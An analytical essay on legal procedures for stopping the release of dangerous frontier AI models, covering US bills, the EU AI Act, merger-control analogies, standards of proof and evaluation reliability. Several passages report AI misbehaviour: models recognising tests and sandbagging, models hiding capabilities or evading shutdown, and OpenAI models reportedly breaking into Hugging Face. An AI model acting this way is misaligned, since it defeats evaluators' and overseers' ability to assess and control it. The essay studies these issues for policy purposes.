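Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues proposed a federal power to bar a model's release in December 2024. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have had a new office in the Commerce Department design an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would have run the evaluation and submitted the results. The under secretary in charge of the office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if the model posed "insufficiently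 mitigated" risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The bill expressly covered open-source releases. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Formally, the under secretary had to reach a conclusion before prohibiting anything. But the question in the review was whether the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the danger, so a developer that left this in doubt would probably have lost. The bill set no standard of proof. It did require comparing what a person could do with the model to what they could do without access to any covered frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could therefore have argued that a textbook or a smaller model gave the same help, but not that a rival's equally large model did.

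The bill banned the release of a model that the under secretary had prohibited, but it did not expressly ban the release of a model still under review. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on timing. Without them, a developer might have submitted alarming test results and published the model's weights the next day.

A developer that received a prohibition could ask for a second review, which the office had to finish within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary, who had another 90 days to confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". The bill had no provision on courts, so the Administrative Procedure Act would have applied. A prohibition is a final agency action, and a judge would have reviewed whether it was arbitrary, the same deferential test as under the FRONTIER Act. The developer could probably have skipped the internal appeals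 and sued at once. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an agency can require an internal appeal that the statute leaves optional only if it suspends its decision during that appeal. Commerce would have been very unlikely to suspend a prohibition on a model that it thought could help to make a weapon.

China has a working system of this general kind, though it was built for other dangers. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The authorities run their own tests of services, and a company cannot properly launch until they accept its filing. The system therefore works much like licensing, and the company has to show that it qualifies.

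The technical requirements that a national standards committee published in February 2024 set pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, which discourages a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps this approach.

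Pass marks have an advantage over "unreasonable risk" because a company can check before filing whether it will pass. They suit harms that are frequent and individually small. The Chinese tests mainly cover banned political content, along with discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and similar problems, and the authorities can tolerate a few bad answers in a hundred. That tolerance would not work for severe harms, because a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so publishing weights for download doesn't by itself require a filing.

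A company whose filing fails can in principle either ask a higher authority to reconsider the decision or sue under China's general law on administrative cases. The rules on generative AI create no separate appeal. Since the company will need the same regulator's acceptance for its next service, it has a strong reason to change the model quietly rather than contest the decision.

### A ban for skipping the test

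Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with its requirements. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

A developer must take part in the programme and give the department the information it requests, which can include the code, training data and weights, but its model doesn't have to pass the tests. As under Senator Warner's bills, a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after a terrible result.

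Within a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. So the bill is best understood as a way to gather evidence for a later decision about bans.

### Ordering a model off the market

The European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026, when its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model if it can't tell from the company's documents whether the model complies with the Act. The office can also test models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

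Article 93 then allows the Commission to "request" that the company comply with its ordinary duties, implement mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word "request" is misleading, because a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request mitigations if its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It must therefore produce evidence for its concern, but it doesn't have to prove that harm is likely. Read literally, this test applies only to mitigations, and the article requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would find it hard to defend a withdrawal on weaker evidence than it needs to request mitigations, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

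Before requesting anything, the AI Office may choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers adequate mitigations during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Most cases that end formally will probably end this way. The company also has a right to be heard and normally gets at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

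A company that objects to the final decision can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, usually within about two months. The decision stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. EU judges generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless it has made an obvious error. But they do check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and capable of supporting the conclusion, as the Court of Justice explained in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). If the Commission acted against Model M based on one disputed test, its lawyers would have to show that the test supported the decision, but not that it was the best test available.

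All this was designed mainly for models already on the market. The Act has no approval stage, so a developer may release a model before hearing from the AI Office.

The American AI Kill Switch Act has a similar purpose but relies much less on tests. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to shut down or slow a model. Possible triggers include a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies would have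 to build the technical means to comply and could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

Most of those triggers are things a model has done. An evaluator might catch a model concealing its abilities, but a finding that Model M could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't obviously fit any of them. The Secretary would decide first, and the company would have to challenge the decision afterwards. Unless the bill gives it a special route, the company would have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, where courts defer to the agency. A kill switch would also do little about weights that are already public.

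### Making the government persuade a judge

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company's accompanying framework proposed mandatory independent testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Quartz (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime, under which a manufacturer must satisfy the agency that a new aircraft design is safe before selling the aircraft to airlines.

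The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress would work differently. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

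An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to stop the release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other federal department could suspend the model.

Commerce would carry the burden of proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's report, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The developer wouldn't need to appeal against Commerce, because Commerce could not stop a release itself. The losing side could presumably appeal the judge's decision to the federal appeals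 court.

### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Hashim's main complaint is that Anthropic's draft makes a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Both texts use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary issues an order that the developer has to get overturned, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until Commerce has won.

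Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The judge would almost certainly consider that harm anyway, having already found an imminent risk of a catastrophe before weighing the developer's losses. But the statute would still give a hesitant judge an explicit reason to refuse the order and no explicit reason to grant it.

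Other critics focused on the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. That would do more damage under this draft than under most designs because, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator missed or played down the danger, Commerce would have very little evidence to show a judge.

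Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so a court should apply "a meaningful standard". The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Cimino also accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The thresholds came from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

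Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse. In June, Commerce took two of its models offline over a jailbreak that revealed minor software flaws. If the draft had been law, and the only way to take the models offline, Commerce would have had to show a judge that these flaws imminently threatened $1 billion in damage. It almost certainly couldn't have, so the models would have stayed online. A developer without Anthropic's money and contacts might need that protection even more.

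Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but still concludes that the government should take the model down first and argue about it afterwards, because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. Officials already do this, as the June order showed, and a formal procedure with quick court review would be better than another improvised one. Mowshowitz adds that the workplace comparison supports faster action than Anthropic's draft appears to allow. Under the federal workplace safety law, the Labor Department can get a temporary order against an imminent danger before the employer has received notice. Such an order lasts at most five days, which keeps the employer's loss small if the department is wrong.

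Cimino also said in the statement that the power to go to court "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls." Commerce used export controls to stop the models in June. If the draft leaves those controls intact, an official who doubts that a judge would be convinced could send the company another letter instead of going to court. Officials would then be less constrained than the critics fear, which would also give developers less protection than Anthropic hopes for.

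The draft would also override some state laws and, according to Hashim, stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States are already trying to use their courts this way. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to get.

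Anthropic gave way on this part first. Cimino said that the company would revise the language to make it clearer that states keep an important role, including over standards for evaluators. By late November Amodei had gone further, writing that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. It presents them as an early outline, so the October draft remains Anthropic's only detailed text on how a judge would stop a release.

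### How merger control does it

American merger regulators routinely ask judges to stop deals before they happen. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. In a small percentage of cases, an agency demands more documents, and the companies generally have to wait another 30 days after supplying them. An agency that still objects must persuade a federal judge to issue an injunction, because it can't block the merger itself. If it presents evidence that the merged company would dominate its market, the companies may have to explain why competition would survive.

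An agency challenging a merger has an easier task than Commerce would have under Anthropic's draft, for two reasons. Antitrust law forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, so the agency has to show only that the harm is probable. And when the FTC asks for a preliminary injunction, the judge weighs the public interest on both sides, including the interest in stopping an unlawful merger.

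The waiting period matters at least as much. It gives the agency time to investigate before the companies combine, and once the agency sues, the companies usually agree or are ordered to wait until the judge rules. Neither Hashim's account of Anthropic's draft nor TechSpot's mentions an equivalent.

Even with a waiting period, a court can be too late. In June 2007 the FTC sued to stop Whole Foods, the organic supermarket chain, from buying its rival Wild Oats. A judge refused the injunction about ten weeks later, and the companies merged before the end of August. In July 2008 an appeals court ruled that the judge had been wrong, but Whole Foods had already closed or converted some of the Wild Oats stores. In 2009 Whole Foods settled the case by agreeing to sell 32 stores and the Wild Oats brand. That partial remedy was possible because stores can be sold, but nothing could be recovered if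 the FTC won a case over Model M too late.

Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard is a rare case in which the same deal went before a regulator that could block it and a judge who was asked for an injunction. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can prohibit a merger itself, and did so in April 2023 because it feared that Microsoft would dominate cloud gaming. Microsoft could appeal, but the tribunal would have considered only whether the CMA had acted lawfully and rationally. In the United States, the FTC had to persuade a judge that its case was likely to succeed, and it failed to do so in July.

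The comparison is imperfect because the two agencies emphasised different markets and Microsoft had offered rivals new contracts by the time the American judge ruled. But the procedure clearly affected the outcome. Microsoft didn't have to change the deal for the FTC. For the CMA, it agreed to sell the cloud rights to Activision's games outside the European Economic Area to Ubisoft, and the CMA cleared the revised deal in October. The CMA's refusal was formally a ban, but its practical effect was to get a mitigation.

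### The Senate talks

The same choice between an official's order and a judge's has held up the Senate talks between John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Thune said in September that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*).

Their bill would let the government block unsafe models and require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan. A company could challenge a block in federal court, which suggests that the government would act first and the company would have to sue, as with the CMA's prohibition of the Microsoft deal. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers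 to work with government experts.

After the talks stalled in September, the senators seem to have come close to a deal in October. Newsquawk, citing the political news outlet Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic then put the deal on hold. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of AI systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power".

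An injunction normally comes from a judge, so this phrase could mean that Commerce would get standing permission to ask a court for orders whenever it found a danger, which is close to what Anthropic's own draft allows. It could also mean that Commerce could stop models by itself, for as long as it thought necessary. Anthropic's objection makes much more sense if the senators intended the second meaning. The objection would then also fit the rest of Anthropic's position, which is that officials may ask for a model to be stopped but someone else should decide.

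The three senators had published no text by then, so these details all come from anonymous sources. Any deal would have to include Cruz's committee, whose top Democrat announced a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The other Democrats therefore might not support an agreement between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar.

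### Model M before a regulator and before a judge

Suppose the experts for and against the finding on Model M are equally convincing, and the planned release is again 30 days away.

Under the 2024 bill, the developer sends its results to the Commerce Department on day 0. In this example, regulations have closed the gap in the bill, so the developer must wait for the review. The under secretary has until day 90 to decide whether the developer has sufficiently mitigated the danger. The experts disagree, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so the under secretary isn't satisfied and prohibits the release. The developer receives the decision by day 95. A second review, including notice of its result, could last until day 190, and an appeal to the Secretary could last until day 280.

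The developer could instead sue on day 95, but it would have to show that the prohibition was arbitrary. It could hardly do that when half the experts agreed with the under secretary, so the weights would stay offline.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator tells Commerce about the finding by day 3. Commerce needs its own evidence and might manage to file its case by day 15. The judge hears the same experts and can't tell who is right about the test, so Commerce loses because it has the burden of proof. It might lose even if the judge believed the evaluator, because the developer could still dispute that the risk is imminent.

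The judge also might not finish by day 30. The developer could then publish the weights before the case ends, unless the law makes it wait. Commerce could ask for a temporary restraining order. Under the ordinary federal rules, an order issued without notice to the developer lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the developer's consent. An order issued on day 15 would therefore last until day 43 at most. After that, Commerce would need a preliminary injunction, for which it would normally have to show that it was likely to win, and it can't show that if the evidence is evenly balanced.

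A drafter who wants judges rather than regulators to decide could copy the waiting period used in merger control and forbid developers to publish a model's weights until, say, 60 days after Commerce receives the evaluator's report. That would give Commerce time to run its own tests and the judge time to rule before anyone could download the weights. Commerce would still lose in court if its evidence was no better than the developer's.

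## How strong must the evidence be, and who should have to supply it?

Under the "more likely than not" standard, Commerce would lose an evenly balanced case. That standard suits a dispute between neighbours over a $2,000 loan, where a wrong ruling costs either of them the same amount. It is a poor fit for Model M because publishing weights that help someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than holding back a harmless model for a year. A sensible decision-maker would therefore act on weaker evidence.

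### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. *H* is the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. *D* is the loss from stopping a safe one, such as revenue the developer never earns and research that users never do. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Stopping is the better choice when

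*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If *H* is four times *D*, the threshold is 20%, and if *H* is 99 times *D*, it is 1%.

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) applies the same reasoning to legal decisions that permit or forbid future conduct, such as licences, merger approvals and injunctions. The probability of harm needed to forbid the conduct "could be anything", and it is very low when the possible harm is great. An examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than of one who wants an ordinary licence. Doctors likewise may recommend a cheap, harmless treatment to patients who probably don't need it, but keep a risky one for patients who almost certainly do. "More likely than not" is the best rule only if wrongly permitting and wrongly forbidding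 do equal harm, which courts usually assume without much discussion.

### Testing Model M twice

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *H* is $1 billion and *D* is $100 million. The threshold is then 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Suppose also that 5% of models like Model M are dangerous, and that the evaluator's test flags 80% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and 10% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate).

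In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. A safety test flags 40 of those, along with 95 of the 950 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 29.6% chance (40 in 135) of being dangerous. It is still right to stop all 135 flagged models, even though most of them are safe.

If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags Model M, the probability rises to 77.1%. If the second test is negative, the probability falls to 8.6%, just low enough for release.

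Courts seldom put percentages on their stricter standards of proof. US states need "clear and convincing" evidence before they can confine a mentally ill person as dangerous, and Kaplow notes that some people loosely equate this standard with a 75% probability. For "beyond reasonable doubt", commentators often suggest 90% or more.

| Test results | Probability of danger | Above the 9.1% threshold? | More likely than not? | Clear and convincing (about 75%)? | Beyond reasonable doubt (about 90%)? |
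|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | No | No | No | No |
| One positive | 29.6% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Positive, then negative | 8.6% | No | No | No | No |
| Two independent positives | 77.1% | Yes | Yes | Just | No |

Under the formula, Model M should be stopped after one positive test, but a court applying the civil standard would let the developer publish it. Some legal standards are lower than the civil one. The FRONTIER Act uses the phrase "adequate evidence" without defining it. Federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, and a 29.6% chance might meet that standard.

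A second test would save only about $4 million on average, before the cost of delay. After one positive result, stopping the model has an expected loss of $70.4 million, which is the 70.4% chance that it is safe multiplied by $100 million. Another positive wouldn't change the decision. A negative, which has a 69% chance, would lead to a release with an expected loss of $85.6 million instead of a ban with an expected loss of $91.4 million. If *D* builds up evenly over a year, a retest that takes longer than about three weeks would lose more through delay than it saves.

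If the second test were more accurate, catching 95% of dangerous models and flagging only 5% of safe ones, it would be worth about $52 million, and waiting several months for it would make sense.

These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. But the second evaluator might use many of the same questions, so that half the time its result just repeats the first. Two positive results would then give a probability of 40.8%, which no longer meets even the civil standard, and the retest would be worth only $2 million. If the second result always repeats the first, it adds no information. A law that entitles a developer to a second opinion should therefore require a different method as well as a different evaluator.

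### Why critics want a higher threshold

The formula is only as reliable as its estimate of *H*, and estimates of catastrophic harm are speculative. If *H* is $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold for release falls to about 1%. Model M's chance of being dangerous would exceed that before any testing, and would still be 1.2% after a negative first test, so an official who chose the $10 billion figure would have decided the case before the evaluator started work.

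The best available estimates rely on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that survey respondents judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results of a real trial and one another's answers. Evidence can therefore narrow the range for *H*, though the estimate is still a forecast.

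Officials may also underestimate *D*. A model with enough knowledge of biology to be dangerous might also speed up work on vaccines, and patients who never get a medicine don't know whom to blame. If *D* is $1 billion, the threshold for Model M goes back up to 50%. Kaplow adds that the prospect of refusal discourages investment in both good and bad projects, so *D* should include the lost benefits of some models that nobody builds.

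The starting probability is just as uncertain. If only 1% of such models are dangerous, a positive test means Model M has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, and it may be released. If 20% are, the chance is 66.7%. Doctors can estimate how common a disease is from thousands of patients' records, but regulators have nothing comparable for AI models.

Kaplow thinks a high threshold may be especially valuable where a government might abuse its power by using the law against its opponents, and notes that this can happen in civil cases against companies as well as in criminal ones. AI developers have reason to worry about such abuse, since a judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic unconstitutional. But Kaplow also notes that a high threshold protects the targets of abuse only by making every legitimate case harder too.

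These are good reasons to distrust a number that an official picks during a dispute. They are weaker reasons for using 50%, which also assumes something about the losses, that *H* and *D* are equal. Congress could set ranges for both losses before anyone knows which company will be affected, and limit abuse by keeping orders short and requiring written findings. That would be safer than allowing a release with a 30% chance of causing a $1 billion loss.

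### How reliable are the tests?

Nobody knows how often a test for biological danger would catch a dangerous model, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to try it on. Researchers do know several ways the tests go wrong.

Evaluators can miss a capability because they give the model too little time, too few tools or poor instructions, a problem called under-elicitation. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of hacking skills, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when the budget per task doubled from $5 to $10. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its cyber tests rises by about the same amount each time it doubles the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports gains in mathematics and other fields, and concludes that fixed-budget tests increasingly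 understate what newer models can do.

In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on a hacking benchmark. But an evaluator can't tell in advance which models will benefit from a larger budget, so it has to run the larger test to find out.

Some testing errors are more basic. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity quiz on which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The quiz limited answers to five tokens, but the server running the model rejected any limit below 16. It returned 2,189 error messages, which the scoring program treated as answers. With a limit of 16, the model scored 81.4%.

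These mistakes make a model look weaker than it is, so a negative result deserves less trust than a positive one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's test as a lower bound on what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls current tests "not yet sufficient to rule out" a harmful capability. If each test caught only 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a positive followed by a negative would leave a 12.8% chance that Model M is dangerous, and the second test would no longer clear it.

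Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous skill (known as sandbagging) or behave better than it would with real users.

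The study measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they behave differently when they do, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the test so often that the results were unreliable.

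A regulator shouldn't treat such a refusal as an adverse finding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that weak tests create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden capability. Counting every suspicion of sandbagging as a positive result would mainly raise the false-positive rate.

### When evaluators disagree

Two competent evaluators can also reach different verdicts because they define danger differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon researchers and outside specialists tested an unreleased model. They recruited 527 people with little relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model's help and others had only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing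 which ones had been written with the model's help. If two experts' scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or 30 points apart on a percentage scale, the researchers brought in another expert.

Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better for between 19% of the plans (biological) and 69% (chemical). These rates were well above the study's 10% threshold in all four fields, so an evaluator using this measure would have issued four adverse findings. An evaluator who instead measured whether the model made plans materially better than a search engine did would have issued only one, for radiological weapons.

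The researchers had set their criteria in advance, so nobody could choose the more convenient measure afterwards. After the developers added training data to address the radiological problem and updated the content filter, the model passed a repeat of the test. The developer of Model M could copy the retraining but not the filter.

The second measure also set a standard of proof. A material improvement had to be at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Scientists use that convention to avoid announcing effects that aren't real. A regulator who adopts it unchanged treats false alarms as worse than missed risks, but the reverse is true for Model M.

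### From test scores to laboratory work

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a terrorist group would need a beginner to succeed at laboratory work, which these questions don't test.

AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

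The laboratory evidence is much less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

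That result offers limited reassurance. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. If a test of Model M had 36% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, a negative result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.4%.

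The AI models of 2025 may also have held the novices back more than their own clumsiness did. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them completed the task. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right pieces with a suitable method, after frequent bad advice from the models, which raises the success rate from 12 in 56 to 12 in 29. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

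For an open-weight model, the most useful comparison is with models that people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that made this comparison. Before releasing Beam, the company gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and covered only one pathogen, so it provides limited evidence. But Model M's evaluator made no such comparison, and one would help considerably in estimating *H*.

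A court could thus hear that AI helps novices a great deal, based on the computer study, or hardly at all, based on the laboratory trial. Both would be accurate accounts of different experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring each stage of an attack and each type of user separately.

### Who should supply the evidence?

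A law can split the burden of proof by requiring one party to produce evidence and giving the other the burden of persuasion, which means that the second party loses if it doesn't convince the decision-maker.

Moving the burden of persuasion has less effect than people often expect if the standard stays the same. After one positive test, Model M is 70.4% likely to be safe, so its developer would win under the civil standard whether the government had to prove danger or the developer had to prove safety. The law could stop the model by letting the government act on a 9.1% chance of danger, or by requiring the developer to show with 90.9% confidence that the model was safe. These two rules give the same result when both sides have the same evidence. But if nobody has tested the model properly, the model stays offline under the second rule and is probably released under the first.

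The developer is the strongest candidate to supply the evidence because it has the information. It holds the model's weights, training data and versions without safeguards, and can start testing months before anyone else knows the model exists. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' testing as often highly opaque to outsiders. The legal economists Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier argued in 1997 that putting the burden of proof on the side that can get the evidence more cheaply saves money, unless that side is very likely to be right anyway.

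A developer that has to produce evidence will be tempted to run weak tests, which are cheaper and more likely to give the answer it wants. It should therefore also have to give independent evaluators access and disclose how each test worked. If the method is not disclosed, a reported capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

Another argument is that whoever creates a risk should have to justify it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this view and recommends making developers responsible for demonstrating safety. This seems fair because the developer earns money from the release while other people bear much of the danger. But current tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, so strictly requiring developers to do so would block the release of nearly every powerful model.

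Whether it is reasonable to make developers show that a model is below a danger threshold depends on what happens when they can't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in a trial of bioweapons planning, people helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so in May 2025 it treated the model as though it had and released it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic in effect placed the burden of proof on itself, and the consequence of not meeting it was moderate. The same rule would have been far harsher if uncertainty had led to a ban.

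The traditional answer is that the party seeking to restrict another should have to prove its case. This rule protects developers from officials with weak evidence or bad motives, and free-speech law may require it for some publications. It works poorly if the government must also find all the evidence, because a developer could then improve its chances of avoiding restrictions by learning as little as possible about its own model.

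The developer should have to produce the evidence, and the government should have to prove its case. When the harm could be severe and irreversible, the standard of proof should be well below "more likely than not."

### Shifting the burden

Courts already shift burdens between the parties during a case. Under *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a rejected job applicant who alleges racial discrimination must first show basic facts, such as that they were qualified and that the employer kept looking for someone else. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. If it does, the applicant has to prove that the reason was a pretext. The employer has to answer because only the employer knows why it made the decision, but the applicant keeps the burden of persuasion throughout.

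A similar sequence would work for Model M. The developer would first hand over the model and its own test results. The government would then have to present a credible adverse finding, disclose its method and show that the probability of danger was above the threshold. One positive test would be enough on the invented numbers. The developer would then have to answer the finding, perhaps with a different test, a mitigation or a comparison with models already available. The release would stop if the developer gave no answer. If it gave a serious one, the government would have to explain why the remaining danger still exceeded the threshold.

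This sequence also gives officials a reason to keep investigating. Kaplow observes that a higher evidence threshold can lead enforcers to bring fewer cases and put more work into each. A low threshold could have the opposite effect and tempt an agency to stop after one cheap test. The agency would be less tempted if it had to rebut the developer's answer.

### Safety cases

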